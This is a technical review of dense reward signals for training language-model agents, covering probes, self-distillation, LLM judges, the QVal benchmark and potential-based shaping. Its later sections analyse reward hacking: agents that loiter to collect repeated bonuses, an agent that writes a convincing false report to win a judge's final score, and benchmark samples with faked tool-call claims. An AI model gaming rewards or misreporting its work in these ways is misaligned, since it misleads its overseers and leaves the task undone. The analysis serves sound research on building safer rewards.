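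The first search gets no credit in the table, though it found the links that the agent then opened. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights proportional to 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This raises the first search's credit to 0.65. They multiply each call's average by 0.2 and add the result to the GRPO advantage, which still depends on whether the final answer is right. The last few calls also receive extra credit or blame for the outcome.

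BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that require long searches in a fixed collection of documents. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from ordinary outcome training, and the step credits added about six points. They also helped on three benchmarks that use the open web. In ablations with the smaller model, changes in the raw log-probability gave 32.4%, while the log-ratio gave 35.5%. Spreading credit over too many later calls lowered the result to 28.9%, slightly worse than GRPO. Each ablation was run only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

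TRACE works without a judge or repeated runs, but it requires the answer, so it can't help an agent choose actions on a new question. The answer must also be short. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would work for a software patch spread over several files, since many different patches can be correct.

Even for short answers, the score measures how likely the frozen model is to give the answer, which can differ from the agent's chance of success. A page that lists the right name among fifty others may raise the score without providing any evidence that the name is right. Ruling out a wrong lead may be useful but earn no reward.

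### Scoring an attempt again after feedback

A model can often see what went wrong once it has read an error message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use this ability without asking the model for a verdict. The model first answers a question x. It then receives feedback f, such as an error message, a failed test or a correct solution from another of its own attempts. With the feedback in its prompt, the model computes the probability of each token of its original answer again. The advantage of token yₜ is

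log [π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, the token gets a score of −2.3, and a token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The negative scores were mostly on the part of the code that set the end of the range.

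This signal is again a ratio between two versions of a policy, but the better version is the same model with more information. Training moves the model towards what it would have written given the feedback. The extra computation is small because the model only processes an existing answer, which is much faster than generating a new one. The method also scores alternative tokens, usually the 100 most likely ones at each position.

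On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues gave every token in an answer the average of that answer's scores, the method still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback helped even without token-level scores. Token-level scores improved the results further.

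The signal depends on how well the model can interpret feedback. The improvement over GRPO was small with Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, and GRPO did better with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the GRPO advantage helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt larger Qwen3 models.

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are biased estimates of what raises the expected reward. The sample solution may be one source of bias. If it uses algebra and the original answer used a valid geometric argument, the tokens of that argument become less likely. Consistent with this, showing the model only its own correct solutions gave 42.6% in an ablation, and adding the output of the failed tests raised this to 48.3%.

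### Predicting success from activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict something from these numbers. If a probe can predict whether an answer will be right, the hidden states contain information about value, even if that information never appears in the model's output.

Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. A probe that used less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state did about as well as one that used all of them. They call this small set "value neurons". Before the model began its answer, the probe's average AUC over four models and two benchmarks was 0.67. (AUC is the chance that a question the model will solve gets a higher prediction than one it will fail, so guessing gives 0.5.) But question length alone gave 0.62,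 and it beat the probe on both benchmarks for one of the four models. Much of what the probe detects at this point may be the question's difficulty. The value network that *VinePPO* tested had the same limitation.

A second probe is closer to a dense signal because it predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. Xu and colleagues trained it on estimates made by repeated runs after each paragraph. They used it to choose among four continuations, as in their test of the probability ratio, and average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice. The probe takes little compute to use, but training it requires the repeated runs that the other signals in this section avoid. The researchers also trained it only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, and picked the layer that worked best.

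GRPO needs many attempts at the same question to estimate the average reward precisely. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which uses only two attempts per question during training and predicts the average with a linear probe. The probe's inputs are hidden states from the question and from the end of the reasoning, plus measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens.

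Using an attempt's own hidden states to predict its baseline would bias the training. If an attempt succeeds and the probe predicts 0.95 from hidden states that already reflect its reasoning, the advantage is only 0.05, so the attempt hardly affects training, however unusual the success was. POISE avoids this by predicting each attempt's baseline from the hidden states of the other attempt. Without this exchange, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

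With equal compute, POISE averaged 58.10 over 17 benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.75 for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. With OLMo-3-7B, POISE averaged 49.92 and DAPO 47.96. A version that used the other attempt's reward as the baseline, without a probe, scored 56.42 with Qwen3-4B and 48.32 with OLMo-3-7B, so the probe added about 1.6 points. POISE predicts only the value of the question as a whole, so every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage. Choi and colleagues leave values for single tokens or turns to future work.

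### Whether the model uses the value it contains

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could probably recover the length of a question, but this wouldn't show that the model relies on length to decide anything. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and observing what happens.

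Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how accuracy changed when they did this in the second layer.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Normal | Value neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
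| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left MATH500 accuracy at 77.0%. The model needs the chosen neurons for reasoning, but their role may be unrelated to value. Reasoning tasks require longer answers than factual recall tasks, so damage to anything that keeps long text coherent could produce the same pattern. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that simply have large activations.

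*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) offers better evidence of use. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each try. They then ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations and took its hidden states for the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule. They subtracted the average hidden state before the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule from the average after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis, and a hidden state's position along it serves as its score.

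The axis came from a guessing game, but it also tracked confidence in mathematics. Scores were lower in solutions that contained phrases such as "Wait", and they dropped just before the model changed its approach. The researchers then shifted the hidden states along the axis while the model worked. Shifts towards high value made it backtrack less and output "yes" more often when asked whether its answer would be correct. The same shifts made it output "yes" less often when asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, so the effect was not just a bias towards the word "yes". Shifts towards low value had the opposite effects. This suggests that something along this direction influences whether the model continues with its current approach.

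Confidence can differ from value, though. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with altered versions. Replacing all variable names with single letters doesn't change what a program does, but it separated the two versions' scores more clearly than real bugs did. They also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a certain word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. The preferred word then had the highest score 36.2% of the time, up from 21%. Using the word in variable names also made the models explain their code less, as shifting them towards high value does. An agent that learned from such scores could earn reward for clear names or favourite words. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the experiments don't test whether the axis can rank the actions available in a state.

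### Similarity to a description of the goal

An embedding model turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, in such a way that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can use this to reward an agent for approaching a goal. It embeds the goal description g and the current observation o, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (o · g) / (|o| |g|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The change in this value from one step to the next can serve as a dense reward. The method needs only a description of the goal and a small model, and it works for images if the embedding model covers both images and text.

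The weakness is that two situations can involve the same things but differ in how close they are to the goal. "The red block is on the blue block" and "the blue block is on the red block" contain the same words, and "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed" differ by only one word. Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried using the likelihood of a whole instruction as a score. One remedy is to have a language model first break both descriptions into objects and their attributes, and then compare the objects one by one. This makes the position of the red block a separate item, but any detail the model leaves out can no longer affect the reward.

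Similarity to the goal also ignores the route. In a maze, a cell next to the goal but behind a wall scores higher than the door that leads to the goal, so the score can fall when the agent correctly heads for the door.

### Reward functions that a model writes as code

A language model can also write a program that calculates the reward. In Eureka, an early example from 2023, a model wrote a reward function, an agent trained on it, and the model revised the code based on the results. Calculating the reward this way takes almost no compute per step, and people can read and correct the code.

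Choosing what to measure is easier than choosing how much each thing should count. Qu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Latent Reward*, therefore leave only the first task to the language model. Their method, LaRe, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and of each number in the agent's state. It writes several candidate functions, then combines them into an improved one.
2. A program runs the function on random states and returns any error messages until the code works.
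3. The function φ(s,a) turns each step into a few factors, such as speed, stability or energy use.
4. A small neural network f learns to turn the factors into a reward for the step, so that the rewards in an attempt add up to its known total R.

The fourth step minimizes the average of

(R − Σ f(φ(s,a)))²

over recorded attempts, where the sum runs over the steps of an attempt. The data thus determine the weight of each factor. The method suits tasks that provide only a total score at the end.

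Qu and colleagues tested it on simulated robots in MuJoCo. On some tasks, agents that learned from these rewards outperformed agents that received the environment's true reward at every step. This can happen because the true reward defines the goal but isn't always the easiest signal to learn from.

Matching the totals doesn't guarantee correct credit for each step. If every successful attempt in the corridor takes four moves and earns a total of 1, giving each move 0.25 fits the data as well as giving the whole reward to the last one. The factors narrow down the possibilities, but only if the language model picked the right ones. Qu and colleagues prove that their factors make the rewards easier to learn, assuming the true reward can be calculated from them. If the code leaves out something the reward depends on, such as whether the robot has fallen, the network can't recover the reward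 exactly, however much data it is trained on.

The code also needs a state made up of labelled numbers. A simulator provides a robot's joint angles and speeds, and its documentation explains them. A web page or a folder of source files doesn't come with such numbers, so the code would have to extract the relevant facts from text before it could calculate anything.

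## How the methods compare across environments and models

Developers usually test a new dense signal in their own environment, with their own model and training program, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues built QVal to test many signals under the same conditions. They compared 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models as backbones. Simple prompts consistently beat recent, more elaborate methods. How widely this result applies depends on what the reference values measure and which tasks and models the test covers.

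### 21 methods on the same states

Researchers usually evaluate a dense signal by training an agent on it and measuring how well the agent performs. This takes a lot of compute, and poor training settings can make a good signal look bad. Different families of signals also need different training set-ups, so a performance gap between two agents may come mostly from the set-ups rather than the signals.

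QVal evaluates methods without training. Each method scores actions in recorded states, and the benchmark measures the Q-alignment of these scores with a strong reference policy. The families of methods include prompting, intrinsic confidence (how sure a model is of its own output), self-distillation (how a model's probabilities change when it gets extra information) and embedding similarity.

The researchers ran more than 1,200 evaluations of 21 methods in four environments with six backbones. That gives only 504 combinations, so the remaining evaluations probably come from varying the input and the quantity that a method estimates. The researchers tested both text and images, and *SignalBench*, another presentation of the same study, reports that the findings also hold across types of estimated signal.

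The *SignalBench* data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, cover these environments:

| Environment | What the agent does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Carries out household tasks by choosing text commands | 100 |
| FrozenLake | Crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole | 239 |
| OpenApps | Operates simple apps, such as a calendar | 94 |
| TerminalBench | Completes tasks by typing terminal commands | 100 |

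The four environments present different difficulties for a judge. In FrozenLake, everything that matters is visible on a small grid. In ALFWorld, the agent often has to search for an object. Terminal tasks require technical knowledge, and a command's effect may not appear in its output.

### What the ALFWorld reference values measure

Each entry in *signalbench-alfworld* contains a state (as text and as an image), the action an agent took there, and the observation that followed. It also contains reference values for the state and the action, and typically three or four candidate actions to rank. The table shows four entries from two tasks, putting a pepper shaker in a drawer and putting a vase in a safe.

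| Situation | Action | Value of the state | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper shaker in view | Take it | 0.774 | 0.857 |
| Holding the pepper shaker | Go to drawer 1 | 0.857 | 0.903 |
| Searching for the vase | Go to shelf 5 (empty) | 0.698 | 0.735 |
| Still searching | Go to shelf 6 (vase is there) | 0.735 | 0.815 |

All of these numbers are powers of 0.95, which fits a reward of 1 for finishing the task and a discount factor of 0.95. For example, taking the pepper shaker is worth 0.95³, or 0.857, if the agent finishes the task three actions later. The column names, "sv_mc_max" and "qv_mc_max", suggest that each value is the best result from several Monte Carlo runs.

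If so, the values measure how quickly the reference policy can finish. Like other maximums over runs, they don't measure how reliably it finishes. They are then close to a count of the remaining steps, which a language model can often estimate from general knowledge of household tasks.

The values also contain some noise. In the first row, the state has a lower value than the action, although under the best policy a state's value is at least as high as that of any action available there. The agent in the recording finished from this state in four actions, but the state's value of 0.774 corresponds to six, so the runs from this state probably missed the quicker route. Errors of one or two steps could reverse the order of two candidate actions that differ by one step.

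Another limit is that even a perfect judge would fall short of perfect agreement on search tasks unless it saw the result of each action. Shelf 6 has a high value because the vase happens to be there, but an agent that hasn't looked yet has no reason to prefer it to shelf 7, which was also among the candidates. A judge that sees only the state and the proposed action can't tell which shelf is better either. It could if it also saw the next observation, which the data include.

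### The lead of simple prompts

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that simple prompts outperformed the other methods across model sizes, environments, and both text and image input. They also found that methods from the same family performed similarly, so a developer should choose a family before choosing a method within it.

The consistency matters because each environment contributes few states. The Spearman correlation of a random ranking of four candidates has a standard deviation of 0.58 in a single state. The average over 100 states still has a standard deviation of 0.058, so random rankings would often score anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. A small lead in one environment could therefore be luck, but luck is unlikely to produce the same pattern in four environments with six backbones.

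But the Q-alignment result in this test only shows how the methods compare with each other, so simple prompts could beat every other method and still put the wrong action first in many states. Small additions to a simple prompt can also help. Averaging repeated scores or reading token probabilities improved prompted judgements in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues.

### Does the advantage come from the backbones?

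Simple prompts may do well because current models are good at following instructions and assessing written work. Developers train chat models for these tasks, but not to make their confidence or embeddings measure progress towards a goal. Signals based on token probabilities can also change sharply with the underlying model and the prompt format, as they did in TOPReward's results.

Model size made no difference to the main result, which counts against a version of this explanation in which only the largest models can judge well. But this doesn't show that prompting works with every model. When Wang, Brahman and colleagues asked small models to pick the best of four answers, the models' average accuracy was below chance. A more direct test would compare each backbone with its base version, before instruction training. If prompting lost its advantage with the base versions, that advantage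 would come mainly from instruction training.

### Does a strong reference policy favour prompts?

A language model's score for an action depends on an assumption about what happens next. If the assumption is that the agent will act competently, the scores will agree better with a strong policy's values than with a weak one's.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, had a language model compare pairs of observations and trained a score on its preferences. They then measured how well the score correlated with an agent's value function at different stages of the agent's training. In three domains, the correlation was higher later in training, when the agent was better. In Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word, they also programmed a near-optimal player and estimated its values from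 repeated runs. The score correlated almost perfectly with these values.

QVal's strong reference policy therefore suits prompted judgements, but other signals may track different quantities. A model's confidence in an action reflects how that model tends to act, which may be a better guide to what a weak learner can achieve than to what a strong policy would do. The progress advantage, the ratio between a trained model and its reference, measures how training changed a policy under the rewards used at the time. Such signals could estimate these quantities reasonably well and still have low Q-alignment.

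This doesn't make the benchmark unfair, because the reference values come from results in the environment, and a judge can't match them just by preferring well-written explanations. But the ranking of the method families could change if the reference were the learner's own policy.

### Do the other methods need their training set-up?

Some signals are only one part of a training method. *AgentOPSD* (2026) describes several self-distillation methods for agents. These methods compute the gap between a model's probabilities with and without extra information, then use that gap as a gate, as the size of an update or as an additional term in the training loss. The outcome of the attempt can still determine whether training encourages or discourages an action.

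A signal used this way only has to be higher on the steps that mattered. Suppose it gives decisive steps 0.9 and all others 0.1, and a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.25. Multiplying the two gives −0.225 for a decisive mistake and −0.025 for the other steps, so training penalizes the mistake most, as it should. But a test that ranks actions by their scores would put the mistake above harmless alternatives, and so would rate the signal poorly even though it works for training.

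Training results fit this explanation. In *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), a self-distillation method used without GRPO reached 28.1% success on ALFWorld and averaged 0.0% accuracy on questions that require searching for documents, so the signal alone was evidently not enough there. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) instead turns a self-distilled signal into a shaping reward. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reached 94.5% on ALFWorld, 10.1 percentage points above the strongest competing method, but it led by only 0.4 points on search questions.

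In ALFWorld, which is also one of QVal's environments, a family of signals that ranked behind simple prompts in QVal's tests has produced one of the better training results. These findings are compatible because QVal tests the signal by itself, while the training method adds other components. Low Q-alignment in the signal is therefore not enough reason to discard a complete training method, and whether better alignment leads to better training is a separate question.

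### Four kinds of reward in older experiments

Klissarov and colleagues also compared signals by training agents on them. The agents received no reward from the environment, only one of four rewards made with a language model:

- a score from 0 to 5 for the current observation
- a score trained on the model's preferences between pairs of observations, with the option of no preference
- the output of a program that the model wrote
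- the similarity between the observation and a description of the goal

The comparison covered four domains: difficult web tasks from MiniWob, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack, and MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm moves objects. Llama 3 provided the scores and preferences for text, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, provided them for images.

Only the preference-based reward worked in all four domains. Written scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind in NetHack, where games are long and varied. Similarity to the goal did worst overall, which agrees with QVal's finding that prompting outperforms embedding methods. But the similarity method used much smaller or older models (a compact sentence encoder for text and CLIP for images), so part of the gap may be due to the models rather than the method.

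There are also two possible reasons why preferences outperformed written scores. Comparing two observations may be easier than scoring one. The preference method also trained a separate network on many answers, which can average out mistakes, as Lin and colleagues found in grid worlds, whereas written scores went directly to the agent. Training the same kind of network on written scores would separate the two effects. The formats differ even less in MetaWorld, because the model is prompted to judge whether each of the two images satisfies the task, one after the other.

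How well rewards written as code worked depended on what information the model received. In an ablation with camera images, code by GPT-4o gave a success rate of 0% without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. When Llama 3 70B wrote code that used the robot's own position and movement data, the rate was 0% without background knowledge of the environment's functions and 10% with it. The preference method used the smaller PaliGemma model and needed neither a demonstration nor this background knowledge, but it did poorly on some tasks. Agents trained on its preferences succeeded only 15% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole with the robot arm. Training PaliGemma on about 100 captioned images of the task improved this rate considerably.

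With that extra training for MetaWorld, agents trained on preferences averaged 89.93 across the domains, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on rewards designed by people. Klissarov and colleagues don't conclude that preferences are generally better, because a person can always add more knowledge to a reward.

They also tested whether the models understood how the environments work by asking them to predict the next observation. The models were right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. Yet preferences gave a useful reward in NetHack, so recognizing a better situation is apparently much easier than predicting what an action will lead to. The poor predictions are a problem for look-ahead methods in which the language model has to predict the next state, and a reason to show a judge the real result of an action where possible.

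The accuracy of a model's preferences also depends on how familiar it is with the task. In normal Wordle, the model's preferences correlated almost perfectly with the optimal values, but the correlation was very poor when the researchers changed the meaning of the colours. A description of the new rules was also less predictable to the model than one of the normal rules. The result in normal Wordle may therefore be a poor guide to performance on an unfamiliar task of similar difficulty. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may adapt better to changed rules, but testing them only on well-known environments can't show whether they do.

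### When reasoning before the answer helps

Many prompts ask a model to reason before it gives a score. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, using a reference derived from people's behaviour. Their data came from four studies of digital health programs, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. In one study, the program had to decide when a user should receive feedback from a human.

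The researchers gave language models a description of a user and an action, and asked them to predict the reward, such as the user's effort on the next activity, and the user's next state, instead of predicting the value directly. A program calculated the best policy from many such predictions, much as one can work back from the goal in the corridor. The researchers tested that policy in a simulation based on the real data.

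The comparison covered five open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using ten paraphrases of each prompt. All the policies beat the weakest baselines, but only the one from Llama 3.3 70B in the study on human feedback came close to the best possible policy. The best models did about as well as human raters who made the same predictions, but 40 to 200 real observations per action gave much more accurate estimates than any model or the raters.

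Albers and colleagues then added reasoning to the prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models. The table shows how the results changed.

| Study | Predictions of the next state | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive strategies | Worse | Better for Llama 3.3 70B with a longer prompt |
| Activities for quitting smoking | Mostly unchanged | Similar |
| Human feedback | Mostly unchanged | Worse for Llama 3.3 70B |
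| Coping challenges | Better | Better for Llama 3.1 8B |

Reasoning also had mixed effects on the predicted rewards. It made them more accurate in the study of persuasive strategies, except with Llama 3.1 8B, and generally less accurate in the study on human feedback. In the human feedback study, Llama 3.3 70B was already close to the best possible policy without reasoning, so reasoning had little room to improve it and more room to make it worse.

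One explanation is that reasoning helps when a task has steps to work through. Predicting whether a smoker will do an exercise after reading a certain message depends on experience, and a plausible argument can turn a good first guess into a worse one. Judging a proof or a terminal session involves more checking, so these results may not apply to those tasks. The models are also older and lack the extensive reasoning training that newer models receive.

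Other changes to the prompt were just as unpredictable. More detail helped in some cases and hurt in others. Adding real examples made the predicted rewards more accurate in one study, but in the study on human feedback, the predictions got worse the more examples the prompt included. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference.

Paraphrasing a prompt often changed the results about as much as changing the model, and the uncertainty ranges of different models overlapped. When a comparison uses only one wording per method, a method can therefore appear better just because its prompt happened to be worded well. QVal's finding that whole families perform similarly is less sensitive to wording than a ranking of individual prompts would be.

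### Longer trajectories

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues motivate their benchmark with agents that take hundreds or thousands of actions, but some of their ALFWorld tasks are much shorter. Assuming a discount factor of 0.95, the recorded attempts with the pepper shaker and the vase took 5 and 11 actions, and a value of 0.158 for one action in a search for a watch corresponds to 37 actions until the end. A judge that does well on tasks this short may still struggle with a longer record.

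*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges get sharply worse on long trajectories. In its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, a judge must pick the better of two trajectories from agents that use tools. The tasks cover refusing harmful requests, recognizing when the available tools can't help, complex planning, and recovering from errors. Trajectories have between 2 and 64 turns, with a median of 9.

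The benchmark makes it hard for a judge to succeed by relying on superficial features. About 70% of the attempts are ordinary runs by various models. The rest contain deliberate faults, such as a forgotten budget limit or a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called. Some of these are good attempts with small edits, and the researchers balanced the pairs by length so that a judge couldn't succeed by preferring longer or shorter attempts.

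All three types of judge tested had substantial difficulty and did worse as length increased: general language models with a prompt, generative reward models that write an explanation before choosing, and conventional reward models that output one score per attempt. The problem therefore isn't specific to prompting.

Some of the decline could come from harder decisions or less certain labels rather than from length. The short attempts come mostly from the tasks about useless tools, while planning and error recovery take more turns and are harder for people to judge. In an audit of 291 pairs, two annotators agreed less on planning and recovery (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on the other tasks (0.81 and 0.86). Comparing short and long attempts at the same type of task would give a better estimate of the effect of length.

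The labels also differ from reference values. Three language models graded each attempt against a list of criteria, and the researchers kept only pairs whose order a further check confirmed. An attempt that completed the task can rank below the other because it repeated a tool call. Discarding ambiguous pairs should make the benchmark easier, but judges still had trouble with the remaining pairs.

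Comparing whole attempts also differs from scoring single steps. Two attempts may differ in dozens of places, any of which could reveal the better one, whereas two possible actions at turn 60 share the same 59 turns of history and differ only at the end. Comparing actions could be easier because the difference is in one place, or harder because the relevant fact may be far back in the history. Measuring Q-alignment separately for early and late steps of long tasks would show which effect is stronger.

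### Closed models, weak learners and unsolved tasks

QVal tests six backbones, all of them open-weight, so it doesn't show how well the strongest proprietary models rank actions. They may do much better. Most closed models can't be used to compare all the method families, because some signals need activations or token probabilities that providers hide. For these models, the useful comparison is between different prompts.

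Q-alignment is harder to measure on tasks that no agent can do reliably, because they have no good reference policy. Suppose the best available agent succeeds 2% of the time after a good action and 1% of the time after a bad one. With eight runs from each, all 16 runs fail 79% of the time, and both actions get a value of 0. It would take more than 1,000 runs per action to reduce the typical error in the estimated difference to half the true difference. Agents need step-level feedback most on these tasks, since outcome rewards are almost always 0. Good Q-alignment on tasks that a strong policy can already solve is only indirect evidence that a judge will help on these harder tasks.

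Some tasks also lack a reliable final reward. For example, researchers can't rerun a project a hundred times from its third week, and experts may disagree about which version ended better. People can still label single steps in these tasks, but the labels measure correctness rather than value.

QVal also leaves out the values of the learner's own policy. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) argues that these are very hard to predict from the state alone, because the judge has to infer both what earns a reward and how this particular policy will behave. The paper proposes giving the judge several other attempts by the same policy at the same task, along with their rewards.

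For example, in the version of the corridor with a small prize in cell 0, the prompt could include a few attempts by an agent that always moves left. From these, the judge could infer that the agent never reaches the goal, so moving right from cell 2 only delays the prize. Without them, the judge would probably evaluate the moves as if the agent were competent and rank moving right first. Running QVal again with the learner's values as the reference, with and without such attempts in the prompt, would show whether simple prompts keep their lead.

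## Training agents on the estimates: faster learning, cost and failure

An agent won't necessarily learn well from scores that rank actions well. The result also depends on how the training program turns the scores into rewards, how much compute the scoring takes, and how the agent's behaviour changes once the scores affect its reward.

### When waiting pays more than finishing

Suppose a language model gives cells 0 to 3 of the corridor the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and gives the goal a score of 1. The order is correct, and an agent that always moved to the best-scoring neighbour would walk straight to the goal. Now suppose a training program adds the score of the new cell to the reward at every step. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stays in cell 3 forever collects

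0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9² × 0.8 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8

Moving to the goal gives the task's reward of 1 plus the goal's score of 1, but it also ends the episode, so the best policy is to wait next to the goal.

Potential-based shaping instead adds the change γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the goal has a potential of 0, waiting in cell 3 gives a reward of −0.08 per step (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8), and finishing gives 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

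| Choice in cell 3 | Task reward only | With the score added at every step | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wait one step, then finish | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 8 | −0.8 |

Each number in the last column is the task's own return minus 0.8, so the choices keep their order.

Giving the scores a smaller weight does not reliably solve the problem. With a weight of λ, waiting forever is worth 8λ and finishing is worth 1 + λ, so waiting is worth more if λ is above 1/7. With γ at 0.99, that threshold falls to 1/79. Long tasks usually need a γ close to 1, which makes even small weights risky.

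*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same risk in reward functions that language models write as code. Bonuses that repeat at every step can favour long attempts or delay completion of the task. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which attempt gets the higher total reward.

### Where shaping's guarantee stops

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress score from 0 to 1 as the potential. They conclude that the scores can be wrong in any state without changing the best policy. In a three-state task, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the task's reward. They don't claim agents learn faster this way. Bad scores can still slow learning, and Wiewiora's analysis of starting values suggests the delay can be extreme.

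The guarantee also depends on the potential at the end of an episode. The proof by Hounwanou and colleagues covers endless tasks, where discounting shrinks the last potential to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in tasks that end, the final potential must be zero. Using the judge's score for the finished attempt as the final potential breaks this condition.

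For example, suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and success earns a task reward of 1. The judge's final score, used as the final potential, is 1 for a success and 0.2 for an honest failure. The agent could instead write a convincing false report, which earns no task reward but always gets a final score of 0.9. With γ at 1, and ignoring the starting potential that both choices share, the honest attempt has an expected return of 0.3 × (1 + 1) + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the false report has a return of 0.9. If the final potential is set to zero instead, the returns are 0.3 and 0, as in the original task.

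Changing subgoals can cause a similar problem. In Hounwanou and colleagues' method, a planner sets a sequence of subgoals, and the formula uses the old subgoal for both scores in a step. Suppose an agent has just picked up a key, and this situation scores 1 for the subgoal "get the key" but 0.2 for the next one, "open the door". The program adds 0.9 × 1 when the agent arrives but subtracts only 0.9 × 0.2 in the next step, leaving a bonus of 0.72 that never cancels. Using the new subgoal's score when the agent arrives would fix this.

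The guarantee applies to the total return, not to each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps in a loop can still earn positive bonuses, even though looping can't raise the total. A training method that credits each step only with its own bonus can therefore lose the guarantee.

A method that uses only each attempt's total reward, such as GRPO, gets no benefit from shaping. GRPO compares attempts that begin in the same state. With γ at 1 and a final potential of zero, the bonuses in every attempt add up to −Φ(s₀), which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Shaping can help if the program calculates a separate return from each step onwards. In a task with only a final reward, that return equals the final reward minus Φ(s), so the judge's score serves as a baseline, as in the training by Shan and colleagues.

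### Adding the average step score to the attempt's reward

*SeekJudge*, the trained judge of agents that operate a computer, combines a score for the whole attempt with the average score of its N steps:

R = S(attempt) + (2/N) × Σ S(step)

Averaging limits the bonus a long attempt can collect, but an agent can still gain by waiting. With the corridor scores above, walking straight from cell 0 to the goal gives an average of 0.7, and waiting 20 steps in cell 3 on the way raises it to 0.78. This judge rates steps rather than states, so it could avoid the problem by giving the waiting steps low scores.

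The training program passes R to GRPO, so the step scores help identify the better attempt, but the agent doesn't learn from them which of its steps were good.

The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates computers, on tasks in the presentation program Impress. The table shows success on test tasks, as measured by the environment's own rules.

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
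| The environment's rules | 30.4% |
| Judge's pass-or-fail verdict | 35.9% |
| Judge's score for the attempt | 33.6% |
| Judge's score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the 5-point gain from adding step scores is only suggestive. The evidence that the judge can replace the rules is stronger. Across two models and three groups of tasks, the full reward beat the rule-based reward by 3.3 points on average, with a standard error of 1.15.

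The version that used the step judgements most directly gave each step its own score on top of R. Overall, it did no better than the version that only averaged the scores. The difference in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across the six combinations of model and task group. The average fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and barely changed for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Faster learning on a robot task and in mathematics

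Kwok and colleagues used their expected scores to train π₀, a robot control model, on a LIBERO task involving a ketchup bottle. After each attempt, Qwen 3.6 35B scored ten frames of the recording. The program averaged three such evaluations and added the score itself, with a weight of 1, to the reward at each step. The training algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, learned from these stored attempts.

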